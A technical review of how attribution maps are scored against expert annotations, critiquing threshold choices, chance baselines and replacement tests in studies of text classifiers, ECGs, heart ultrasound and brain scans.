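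Kamp and colleagues then set *k* separately for each map. Their rule, which needs no human annotations, selects a word if its score is above the sentence average and higher than the scores of both neighbouring words. This selected an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Agreement improved mainly for Integrated Gradients and for gradients multiplied by the input, which removed the lead that other methods had at a fixed *k*.

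Two adjacent words can't both be peaks. If the marked phrase is "truly wonderful film", the rule selects only "wonderful", which has an IoU of 1/3 with the phrase and would count as a miss under IOU F1. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to group words into phrases. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), adapts the rule to compare spans and warns that too high a *k* inflates agreement by including unimportant words.

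Other researchers have set the number of selected words differently. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, average the best IoU for each span over 19 selection sizes. In a second version, they use a size-matched threshold, which keeps as many words as the annotator marked in that text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) chooses the number separately for each text but evaluates the selection by how far the classifier's performance falls without those words, so the number chosen may differ from the number a person would mark.

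### A lower and an upper bound

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) reports both a thresholded score and average precision. The models in the study translate from English to French and can use the preceding sentences. To choose between *il* and *elle* when translating "it", for example, a model needs to know the gender of a noun that may have appeared earlier. Annotators marked such clues, and the researchers tested whether attribution maps highlighted them.

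The thresholded score includes only words that score more than one standard deviation above the mean of their text. In the film-review sentence, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the cut-off is 0.61. This cut-off keeps "truly" and "wonderful" and drops "slow", which raises token F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. The cut-off depends on the scores in each text and doesn't use the human marking.

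Sarti and colleagues call the thresholded F1 a lower bound on plausibility, because a better selection rule might have scored higher, and average precision an upper bound, as if someone had used the best possible rule. The thresholded F1 is a lower bound, since it can't exceed F1 at the best threshold, which would be a true upper bound. Average precision is only a rough guide, because it can be above or below the best F1. In the film-review sentence, average precision is 0.92, and the best F1 is 0.86, with four words selected. But if a text has one marked word and the map ranks it second, average precision is 0.50, while selecting two words gives an F1 of 0.67.

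The two numbers may also measure different things. The researchers use macro F1, which usually averages the F1 for marked words and the F1 for unmarked words. By that definition, a method that selects no words would score 0.47 on a text where a tenth of the words are marked.

They give incomplete annotations as another reason to read their scores as a lower bound. In one of their tests, the method had to find the translated words that depended on earlier sentences. It picked out *vous*, the formal "you", which the model had chosen to match the formal tone of the earlier dialogue. The annotators had marked only pronouns that depend on gender, so this correct finding counted as an error.

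### Toolkits and the meaning of "IOU F1"

ERASER's three plausibility metrics, IOU F1, token F1 and average precision, are still in use. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods on text, offers them alongside measures of faithfulness and complexity. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also reports all three and keeps the original definition of IOU F1, which counts two spans as a match when their IOU is above 0.5.

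Two papers from 2026 use the name IoU-F1 for other formulas. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, "IoU-F1" is 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) over all selected words. This equals token F1, which the paper lists as a separate metric. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, "IOU-F1" is plain IoU, computed after thresholding the scores at each text's median.

The median cut matters because this second paper compares average plausibility between demographic groups. As with the top-half rule on chest X-rays, the highest possible IoU depends on the marked share. It is 0.4 when the rationale covers a fifth of the text and 0.2 when it covers a tenth. A gap between two groups could therefore come entirely from the length of their rationales. The paper also reports average precision, which gives a perfect ranking a score of 1 in both cases.

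EvalxNLP describes the original definition of IOU F1, but its published results look more like plain IoU. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on film reviews, and IOU F1 and token F1 ranked all eight in the same order. SHAP was first, with an IOU F1 of 0.206 and a token F1 of 0.316, and the other seven were within 0.004 of each other on IOU F1. Span matching would be unlikely to follow token F1 so closely, because the two scores were far apart on ERASER's film reviews.

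SHAP also had the highest average precision, 0.290, while the other seven methods had 0.245 to 0.256. Dhaini and colleagues include no random baseline. In ERASER, random scores reached 0.259 on film reviews, so if the annotations and texts are comparable, those seven methods ranked the marked words no better than chance.

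## Heart signals and thresholds tuned on the annotations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an expert can mark the stretches that support a diagnosis much as an annotator marks words. Dobiczek and colleagues had two experts mark 20 ECGs. They then chose the attribution method, treatment of negative values and threshold that gave the best overlap with those marks, and scored these choices on the same 20 recordings.

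### The CineECG study

A standard ECG has twelve leads, each showing the heart's activity from a different direction. CineECG turns them into a single path that traces the electrical impulse through a 3D model of the heart. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations match expert judgement better on this path than on the twelve leads.

They used 8,000 recordings from PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, and cut each to 400 milliseconds. One network, trained on the twelve leads to tell normal from abnormal recordings, was right in 83 per cent of test cases. Another, trained on the CineECG path, was right in 79 per cent.

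The four attribution methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME and two versions of SHAP. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over comparisons with 150 normal recordings, while Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the signal. Because the 12-lead network was more accurate, the researchers also transferred its maps to the CineECG path. If $\Phi_{l,t}$ is the attribution of lead $l$ at time $t$, the transferred value is the sum over the leads, divided by the largest absolute sum in the recording:

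$$\Phi_t=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{12}\Phi_{l,t}}{\max_{s}\left|\sum_{l=1}^{12}\Phi_{l,s}\right|}$$

Ten of the 20 annotated recordings were normal and ten were abnormal, and none came from patients in the training set. The experts saw neither the original diagnosis nor the network's prediction. They marked windows of at least 25 or 50 milliseconds, depending on the part of the heartbeat. If they named a single instant, the researchers marked 10 milliseconds on either side of it.

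The experts saw both displays side by side but marked each one separately, so the 12-lead maps and the CineECG maps are scored against different expert masks. The scoring covers only the leads in which an expert marked something, which raises the marked share *g* and so affects the scores.

### Evidence for "normal"

In these maps, positive values are evidence for "abnormal" and negative values are evidence for "normal". In a normal recording, the parts that support the correct diagnosis therefore have the lowest values, and a threshold would leave them out. Dobiczek and colleagues reverse the sign of the map for normal recordings, then try three treatments: keeping only the positive part, taking absolute values, or rescaling the signed map to run from 0 to 1.

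Here is an invented normal recording with eight time steps:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original map | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Reversed map | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positive part | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
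| Rescaled | 0.29 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The positive part matches the expert's annotation exactly at a threshold of 0.2, and the rescaled map does so at 0.5. The absolute values reach a Dice coefficient of at most 0.75, because step 5 is strong evidence for the wrong class and ranks second. Reversing the sign of the attributions does not change their absolute values.

Without the reversal, the positive part would contain only steps 1 and 5, and any threshold above 0 would give a Dice of 0. A search for the best threshold would therefore choose 0, where every time step counts as highlighted. The Dice would then be 6/11, or 0.55, so a map that points the wrong way throughout would score about as well as the best result in the study.

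On the real recordings, the best treatment depended on the signal. These are the highest mean scores for each treatment:

| Treatment | Dice, 12-lead | Rank correlation, 12-lead | Dice, transferred to CineECG | Rank correlation, transferred to CineECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Absolute value | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.52 | −0.07 |
| Rescaled | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

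The rank correlation compares the order of the map's values with the expert mask and needs no threshold. For the transferred maps, taking absolute values turns a weak positive correlation into a slightly negative one, but the Dice coefficient falls by only 0.04. A reader who saw only the Dice scores would miss this loss of correlation with the experts' marks.

### The search for the best configuration

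The researchers searched the thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for the highest Dice, but they don't specify whether each recording had its own threshold or all 20 shared one. With four methods and three treatments, there were 12 configurations for the 12-lead signal. CineECG had 24, because its maps could come from either network. For each signal, the researchers kept the configuration with the highest mean Dice, which used Integrated Gradients in both cases. The table gives the means with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and adds the best result for maps from the network trained on CineECG itself:

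| Measure | CineECG, transferred from the 12-lead network | CineECG, from its own network | 12-lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.56 (0.51–0.62) | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) | 0.47 (0.44–0.52) |
| IoU | 0.40 (0.35–0.47) | 0.33 (0.29–0.41) | 0.32 (0.29–0.37) |
| Rank correlation | 0.22 (0.11–0.29) | 0.03 (−0.07–0.12) | 0.18 (0.12–0.23) |

Dobiczek and colleagues call the lead of 0.56 over 0.47 significant. The rank correlations, 0.22 and 0.18, are much closer, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. If the experts marked about 30 per cent of the time steps, these correlations mean that a random marked step had a higher value than a random unmarked one in roughly 64 and 61 per cent of comparisons.

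Choosing a configuration and scoring it on the same 20 recordings inflates the result, because the winner is chosen partly for how well it happens to suit those recordings. If all configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 12 would exceed its true score by about 1.6 standard errors on average, and the best of 24 by about 1.9. The intervals suggest standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the inflation would be about 0.03 for the 12-lead signal and 0.05 for CineECG. The real configurations are scored on the same recordings, so their errors are related and the inflation from choosing the best one is probably smaller, but tuning the threshold adds to it.

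The confidence intervals don't correct for this. The researchers computed them by bootstrapping: they drew 20 scores at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 2,000 times, but only with the scores of the winning configuration, so the averages cluster around the inflated mean. To account for the selection, they would have had to repeat the entire search in every round. A simpler remedy is to choose the configuration and a shared threshold on 19 recordings, score the remaining one, and repeat this until each of the 20 has been left out once.

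The intervals also leave out differences between networks, since each signal had only one network. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) retrained ECG networks from different random starting points and compared their attribution maps. For most methods, the mean correlation between the maps was only 0.41 to 0.65.

Selection is unlikely to explain the transferred maps' whole advantage, though, because they scored higher under all three treatments, by 0.05 to 0.13. Summing across leads may help because Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the signal's distance from a baseline. If the baseline is a flat line at zero, the attribution vanishes wherever a lead crosses zero. Dobiczek and colleagues show such gaps in two leads of a recording with a conduction block. Other leads cross zero at other moments, so the sum fills many of the gaps.

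Integrated Gradients may also rank first partly because of which patients were chosen. *Beyond Local Inspection*, which uses the same ECG collection, reports that the method put 96 and 81 per cent of its positive attribution in the regions that guidelines name for two kinds of bundle branch block, which show in the tallest waves. For ischaemia and atrioventricular block, which show in flatter parts of the signal, the figures were 29 and 28 per cent, lower than for a random map. With only ten abnormal recordings, a few more patients with ischaemia could change which method ranks first.

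### What highlighting the whole signal would score

At a threshold of 0, the highlighted region is the whole signal. Its recall is 1 and its precision is *g*, so

$$\text{Dice}_{\text{whole}}=\frac{2g}{1+g}$$

This reaches 0.47 when the experts mark 31 per cent of the time steps, and 0.56 when they mark 39 per cent. Dobiczek and colleagues don't report the share of time steps marked. It could easily be that high, since two windows of 50 milliseconds and one of 25 already cover 31 per cent of a 400-millisecond recording. The guideline regions in *Beyond Local Inspection* cover about 32 to 38 per cent of the heartbeat, judging by how much attribution a random map puts there.

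The study's lowest scores allow a better estimate of what highlighting the whole signal would score. If the researchers ran a separate threshold search for each configuration, as their description suggests, no rescaled map can score lower than the whole signal, because the search includes a threshold of 0, which highlights everything. The lowest scores, 0.42 on the 12-lead signal and 0.46 on CineECG, came from rescaled LIME and Kernel SHAP maps. Highlighting everything would therefore score no more than these scores, and Integrated Gradients would beat it by at least 0.05 on the 12-lead signal and 0.10 on CineECG.

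LIME and Kernel SHAP probably score close to this minimum, since their rank correlations with the expert masks were about 0.01 or less. Kernel SHAP had little chance of doing better because it had to estimate the influence of 4,800 values, 400 for each of twelve leads, from 100 altered copies of the recording, while LIME had 500 copies.

These two methods scored 0.04 higher on CineECG than on the 12-lead signal, although their maps contained almost no information about location on either, so part of CineECG's advantage does not come from better maps. The experts may have marked a larger share of the CineECG path, and each method was tried in twice as many configurations on CineECG. Either would also raise the CineECG scores of informative maps, so the lead of 0.09 probably overstates the benefit of the transfer.

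The researchers suggest that the best threshold is a sign of a map's quality. They argue that if it is close to 0, the map effectively marks the whole signal as relevant. But the only threshold they show is a dotted line in a plot of one recording, so readers can't apply this test.

A low threshold can also have the opposite cause. If a map has a value of 1 at one marked moment, 0.05 at all the other marked moments and 0 everywhere else, its best threshold is 0.05 and its Dice is 1. The threshold also means something different under each treatment, because rescaling moves points without influence away from 0. The share of the signal highlighted at the best threshold would measure focus more directly.

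### Higher overlap where the diagnoses diverged

On CineECG, the mean Dice was 0.59 for abnormal recordings and 0.53 for normal ones. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because an abnormality is often confined to one part of the signal, but an expert has to check the whole heartbeat to call it normal.

They were more surprised that the mean Dice was higher where the network's prediction diverged from the diagnosis (0.57, 0.50–0.63) than where the two agreed (0.50, 0.47–0.52). On the 12-lead signal, the two means were almost equal (0.48 and 0.47). They conclude that the maps can locate the right pattern even when the classification fails, and that clinicians could use them to check what the network focused on.

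The rank correlation averages 0.22 over all 20 recordings, 0.07 over those where the diagnoses agreed and 0.24 over the other group, so the diagnoses can have agreed in only about two or three recordings. The Dice scores are consistent with this. But networks that are right in about 80 per cent of cases should agree with the diagnosis in about 16 of 20. Perhaps the researchers swapped the two labels, in which case overlap was higher where the diagnoses agreed, or perhaps "agreement" refers to a different comparison. Either way, a group of two or three recordings is too small to support the conclusion.

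Another problem for this use is that the researchers reverse the map's sign according to the true diagnosis, so for a misclassified recording it highlights the evidence for the correct diagnosis. High overlap then means that the network had some evidence for that diagnosis in the right place, but it doesn't explain why the network chose the other one. A clinician checking a new patient wouldn't know the true diagnosis, so they couldn't tell whether to reverse the map.

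### Matching the length of the disturbance

Chen and colleagues avoid the threshold search by using a size-matched threshold on their simulated electrical faults. The true region is the *L* samples where the simulated disturbance exceeds a small tolerance ε in either direction, so the rule highlights the *L* samples with the highest attribution.

The size-matching rule removes the effect of a map's scaling and also lowers the score that an uninformative map can get. If the true region covers 30 per cent of a signal, a random map has an expected Dice of 0.30 with a size-matched threshold, but at least 0.46 with a threshold tuned for the best Dice. Tuning uses the full mask to choose the threshold, while size matching uses only the size of the true region.

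That number is still part of what the attribution method is supposed to find. A method whose maps always spread far beyond the fault would not be penalized, because the rule trims every map to the right length. The length also depends on ε, so the procedure still has a cut-off, although it now applies to the signal and is the same for every attribution method.

Size matching also doesn't help with the eight fault types that fill nearly the whole signal, because almost any selection scores 0.997 on them. Including these types can also make unstable maps look stable. Chen and colleagues added noise to the signals and compared the highlighted regions before and after. At the stronger of two noise levels, the mean IoU between the two sets of regions was 0.63 over all fifteen types but only 0.21 over the seven shorter ones.

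Fixing the length can also penalise a conservative map. The researchers combined the maps of five networks by averaging them or taking a low quantile, which is high only where the networks agree. On the seven shorter types, the low quantile raised the mass share from 0.15 to 0.19 but lowered the IoU from 0.30 to 0.27. They explain that the networks disagree most near the start and end of a fault, so the low quantile suppresses those samples. The rule must still highlight *L* samples, so it replaces the suppressed ones with samples outside the fault.

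Size matching removes only the choice of threshold, so other choices can still inflate a score. For interruptions, a map of how much the five networks disagreed had an IoU of 0.33, while the average of their maps had 0.11. The researchers report all eight summaries rather than picking the best one for each fault type on the test signals, which would have repeated the selection problem of the CineECG study.

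Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, applied the same rule to heart signals. Their recordings last about eight seconds and contain early heartbeats, which are the target, among normal ones. They left out normal recordings, where every beat would belong to the target. For each method, they reported the better of two sign treatments. With more than 3,000 test recordings, this choice inflates the scores far less than choosing among 12 or 24 configurations on 20.

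| Method | Size-matched IoU | Effect of removing data points |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.888 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.885 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.423 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.116 | 0.237 |
| Random | 0.109 | 0.004 |

The random baseline shows that LIME and Kernel SHAP barely located the early beats. The CineECG study tuned its threshold and had no random baseline. In that study, the same two methods had Dice scores of 0.42 to 0.46 and looked only moderately worse than the best method.

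The last column measures faithfulness. The researchers smooth out short stretches of the signal in order of attribution, and measure how much faster the network's confidence falls when they start with the highest attribution than when they start with the lowest. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients score almost equally, although Grad-CAM's IoU is more than twice as high. The target covers the whole early beat, which suits Grad-CAM's broad maps. Integrated Gradients may highlight the decisive part of the beat and still miss most of the target.

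Size matching is also impossible when nobody knows the true length. Chen and colleagues tested their networks on voltage dips recorded in a real power network at the University of Cádiz. These recordings have no separate record of the disturbance, and the paper shows their maps without an IoU.

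## Heart ultrasound, the chance level and what the model uses

Overlap compares a map with an expert mask, without changing the input to test whether the prediction depends on the marked region. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, the heart ultrasound study with the 7 × 7 grid, Hyunkyung Han and Min Jung Kim scored the maps of two networks for overlap, then altered the videos to test what the networks relied on.

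The networks estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, define it from the ventricle's volume when it is fullest ($V_{ED}$) and emptiest ($V_{ES}$):

$$\text{EF}=1-\frac{V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

A ventricle that shrinks from 120 to 50 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 58 per cent. Both studies use EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection of 10,030 ultrasound videos in which experts traced the ventricle at its largest and smallest. Han and Kim tested their networks on 1,276 of these videos. They also tested one network on 1,182 videos of children.

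Their overlap score is precision, not IoU, so marked cells that the map misses don't lower it. They cut each frame's map at the 70th percentile, which keeps 15 of the 49 cells if all values differ.

One network, VideoMAE, is a transformer, and its maps combine attention with gradients. The other, R(2+1)D, is a convolutional network, and its maps come from Grad-CAM. As with the chest X-rays, a difference between their overlap scores could therefore come from the network or from the explanation method.

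### Measuring the chance level

Researchers often take the mask's share of the image as the chance level. Han and Kim instead generated random maps, applied the same cut and averaged the scores. The averages were 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

The chance level for IoU depends on how many cells the threshold highlights, but the expected precision of a random selection equals the share of cells the experts marked, however many cells are selected. The measured levels therefore correspond to about 8 marked cells for adults and 6 for children.

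An area ratio can still mislead if it describes a different area from the one the procedure scores. Here, cells only partly inside the tracing can count as marked, so the mask on the grid can be considerably larger than the tracing. The maps may also avoid the black background around the fan-shaped ultrasound sector. If the sector covered 35 of the 49 cells and a map never highlighted the rest, random choices within the sector would have a precision of 8/35, or 0.23, instead of 8/49, or 0.16.

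Han and Kim argue that the area ratio fails because attribution maps have a spatial structure of their own. They don't report the area ratio alongside the measured chance level, so readers can't see how far off it would have been. They say the chance level is lower for children because a child's ventricle occupies a smaller share of the grid, but an area ratio computed on the grid would also have captured this difference.

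### Replacing the ventricle

To test whether a network depends on the ventricle, Han and Kim altered the video as follows:

1. Record the network's estimate for the original video, $\text{EF}_0$.
2. Fill the marked cells in all 32 frames with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound sector, and record the new estimate, $\text{EF}_{abl}$.
3. Restore the video, fill an equal number of cells outside both the ventricle and the highlighted region, and record the estimate for this control, $\text{EF}_{ctl}$.
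4. Subtract the control's effect from the ventricle's:

$$u=|\text{EF}_{abl}-\text{EF}_0|-|\text{EF}_{ctl}-\text{EF}_0|$$

The random pixels keep the brightness values of real tissue but not its structure. Han and Kim avoided filling the cells with black because a black patch inside the sector could itself change the estimate.

A network that does not use the ventricle might still use something else that its map correctly highlights. Han and Kim therefore repeated the test on the highlighted cells outside the ventricle. The last row of the table shows how well overlap identifies the cases where the network depends on the ventricle.

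| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither region matters | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC for identifying dependent cases | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

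For adults, R(2+1)D's overlap is 18 per cent higher than VideoMAE's, but its relative dependence on the ventricle is three times as high. VideoMAE's overlap in cases where neither region matters is almost the same as its overlap across all cases, so its maps highlight the ventricle even when replacing the ventricle has little effect. Han and Kim don't say how large a change has to be for a region to count as mattering, and the 62 per cent figure depends on that cut-off.

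An incomplete expert mask explains few of the cases. In 20 of 600 cases for VideoMAE and 60 of 1,255 for R(2+1)D, the highlighted region outside the ventricle mattered and the ventricle did not.

VideoMAE's AUC of 0.52 means that a case that depends on the ventricle has higher overlap than one that doesn't in only 52 per cent of comparisons. A doctor who saw high overlap for one patient would learn almost nothing about whether the model had used that patient's ventricle. R(2+1)D's 67 per cent is better, but ventricle size may account for some of it, because a larger ventricle makes high precision easier to reach and replacing it alters more of the video.

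Comparing 18 per cent with a factor of three exaggerates how badly overlap fails, because the two ratios have different ranges. Precision can't exceed 1, so overlap can't exceed 1/0.164, or 6.1 times chance. VideoMAE is at 3.55 times chance, so R(2+1)D would need to reach 10.65 to show a threefold difference, which is impossible. The AUC is stronger evidence because it compares cases within one network and doesn't depend on that ratio.

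### Two frames or thirty-two

Han and Kim checked that the random filling did not decide the result. They ran two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, with three new fillings per case in each, and computed the reliability of the average:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{Cov}(A,B)}{\text{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the batches gave identical results for every case. The values were between 0.90 and 0.98, so new random pixels rarely change the result.

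A different choice of frames does change the result. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had traced, VideoMAE's estimate moved by 1.73 percentage points, compared with 1.82 for the control. In 95 per cent of cases, neither region seemed to matter. But the network could still use the 30 untouched frames to make its estimate, so this test alone does not show that it ignores the ventricle.

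The maps are consistent with this explanation. The two traced frames define the ejection fraction, yet they receive 0.985 times the attribution they would get if it were spread evenly over the video.

Han and Kim recommend reporting the AUC alongside overlap, partly because the AUC is more stable. Across three training runs of VideoMAE, the AUC varied by 0.7 per cent and the overlap by 5.7 per cent. This is weak support, because all three AUCs were between 0.508 and 0.515, close to the chance level of 0.5, and a score that stays near chance can be stable without being informative.

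### The printed ratios

VideoMAE's printed overlap ratio of 3.55 doesn't match the other numbers in the paper. Its three training runs had raw overlaps of 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, which average 0.497. Dividing that by the chance level of 0.164 gives 3.03. With this ratio, R(2+1)D's lead in overlap would be 39 per cent instead of 18. R(2+1)D's own ratio of 4.20 can't be checked in the same way because the paper doesn't give its raw overlap.

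All three printed ratios are also higher than the procedure should allow. If a map highlights 15 cells and the ventricle occupies 8, precision can't exceed 8/15, or 0.53. The maximum ratio is 49/15, or 3.27 times chance, for any ventricle that fits inside the highlighted region. Higher ratios are possible if the random maps scored below the marked share, or if fewer than 15 cells pass the cut, for example because most of a Grad-CAM map is zero. Han and Kim don't explain either discrepancy.

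If the raw scores are right, VideoMAE's maps cover about 93 per cent of the ventricle on average. That would leave little room for overlap to be higher when the network depends more on the ventricle, which could be one reason the AUC is so low.

### Correcting a score for chance

Dividing by the chance level is one way to account for it. The more common correction subtracts it and rescales the result:

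$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

The result is 0 for a score at chance level, 1 for a perfect score and negative for a score below chance. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe the general form, which replaces the 1 in the denominator with the highest attainable score. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, is one example of this form. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) applies the correction to the Jaccard index to make questions with different numbers of word variants comparable.

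Suppose one map has an IoU of 0.50 with a mask that covers half the input, and another has an IoU of 0.40 with a mask that covers a tenth. With size-matched thresholds, their chance levels are 0.33 and 0.05. Corrected for chance, the scores are 0.25 and 0.37, so the map with the lower IoU did better relative to chance.

The correction also reverses the order of adults and children in the ultrasound study. If the printed ratios are correct, multiplying them by the chance levels gives R(2+1)D a precision of 0.69 for adults (4.20 × 0.164) and 0.58 for children (4.71 × 0.124). The corrected scores are 0.63 and 0.53. The children's ratio was higher because their chance level was lower, which allows ratios up to 8.1, compared with 6.1 for adults.

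The result also depends on the choice of maximum. With a maximum of 1, VideoMAE's raw average of 0.497 becomes 0.40, which measures how precise the highlighted region is. With a maximum of 0.53, the most that 15 highlighted cells allow, it becomes about 0.90, which measures how close the map came to the best result possible under this threshold.

### Which uninformative map?

A corrected score also depends on which maps count as uninformative. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) shows that the choice of random model can change the ranking of different ways of grouping data. It recommends keeping a known reference fixed and randomising only the result under test. For attributions, that means keeping the expert mask fixed and randomising the map.

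Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, show how much the baseline can matter. They explained a detector of AI-generated photographs on 200 pictures that an AI tool had partly edited, using the requested edit as the mask. They also blurred regions in the order given by each map and measured how far the detector's score fell, compared with following a random map:

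| Map | Average precision | Extra fall in the detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.170 | – |
| Blob in the centre | 0.462 | 0.037, not distinguishable from 0 |
| Researchers' regional map | 0.466 | 0.155 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Decomposition of the network's pooling layer | 0.138 | 0.045 |

The regional map's corrected score is 0.36 with random maps as the baseline, but 0.01 with the centred blob. The blob does not depend on the detector, so most of the regional map's apparent success at finding edits could come from where the edits are in the frame. The last two rows show the opposite problem, where occlusion finds regions that affect the detector but overlaps the edits much less than the blob does, and the pooling map overlaps them less than random noise does.

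In medical images, a fixed map can have a similar advantage if a disease tends to appear in the same place. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) averaged the expert masks from its training and validation X-rays and used the result as the map for every test image. For pneumonia, this map had an average precision of 0.465 and beat all of the eight attribution methods except XRAI, which scored 0.519. But XRAI's maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so its higher score is weak evidence about what the trained network used.

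In research on eye movements, *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018) lists uniform noise, a centred blob and the gaze recorded for a different image as baselines. The equivalent of the last one for heart ultrasound would be to score each patient's mask against another patient's map. All the EchoNet videos show the heart from the same standard view, so a map that always highlights the usual position of the ventricle would score higher than random noise without reflecting anything specific to the patient. Maps swapped between patients would keep this positional bias, which the random maps of Han and Kim may not.

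### The case for and against overlap

Low overlap can reveal that a network relies on irrelevant context. If an explanation method is known to be faithful and its maps keep highlighting a chest tube or the edge of the ultrasound sector, low overlap is a reason to investigate the network. Han and Kim similarly concede that a score at chance level would be informative, and their two networks rank in the same order by overlap as by the replacement test.

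In a study that ranks explanation methods by overlap, though, the same faithful map would rank below one that did not show the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a network can rely on features outside the mask even when the IoU is perfect.

This argument can be tested on networks trained to produce better-placed maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added clues to the correct answer, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training that penalised attribution outside the clothing raised the mass share inside it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the clue no longer predicted the answer rose by at most 1.6 points.

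Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points, although it changed the maps less. This training helped most when the clue was separate from the clothing. When the clue was a colour cast over the whole image, removing the background left the cast on the clothing.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in brain scans. They trained a network to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hit rate on tumours rose from 27 to 36 per cent and the mass share from 11 to 18 per cent. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. These changes were no larger than the spread between test groups, so faithfulness did not clearly improve or worsen.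 Earlier research had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. A map with more attribution inside the tumour may therefore not explain the prediction more accurately.

### When the best-placed map fails a deletion test

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that one attribution map can locate a tumour better than another but be less faithful to what the same network uses. On brain scans, the highest point of their multi-scale map fell inside the tumour in 43 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient at each position instead of averaging it. They then deleted pixels in order of attribution, and the network's average confidence during deletion was 0.51 for their map and 0.44 for HiResCAM. Lower confidence means that the deleted pixels mattered more, so HiResCAM did better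 on this test.

On the insertion test, which restores the most highly rated pixels first, their map did slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.84. The researchers trust insertion more than deletion on brain scans. They argue that deleting scattered pixels damages an image less than deleting one connected region, and that deletion creates scans unlike any in the network's training data. The second objection also applies to insertion, which gives the network incomplete scans too, so it is a poor reason to discount only deletion, the test on which their method did badly.

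Layer-CAM is a clearer example of how overlap can mislead. It had the best hit rate of the existing methods, 31 per cent. When the researchers randomised the weights of the network's final classifier, Layer-CAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.27 for HiResCAM. Layer-CAM can evidently find tumours with a map that hardly depends on how the network classifies them.

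The network may use the tissue around gliomas, which could explain why the median lift of the multi-scale map was only 1.73 for gliomas, against 4.20 for meningiomas. Replacing the surrounding tissue and the tumour separately, as Han and Kim did with the regions in their videos, would test that explanation.

### The limits of replacement tests

The result of a replacement test depends on what replaces the removed part of the image. For an earlier version of their detector, Kuturin and colleagues found that switching from blur to the average colour reversed whether their regional maps did better or worse than random maps. That detector also classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and under blur no map beat a random one. On the improved detector, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one. A map can fail the test because the model's output hardly responds to anything in the image.

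Realistic filling can restore the object it is meant to replace. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), an image-filling model rebuilt removed rose hips from traces left at the edge of the gap, so the network could still recognise them. Widening the gap hid the traces but also removed some of the surroundings, so a change in the prediction could no longer be attributed to the object alone.

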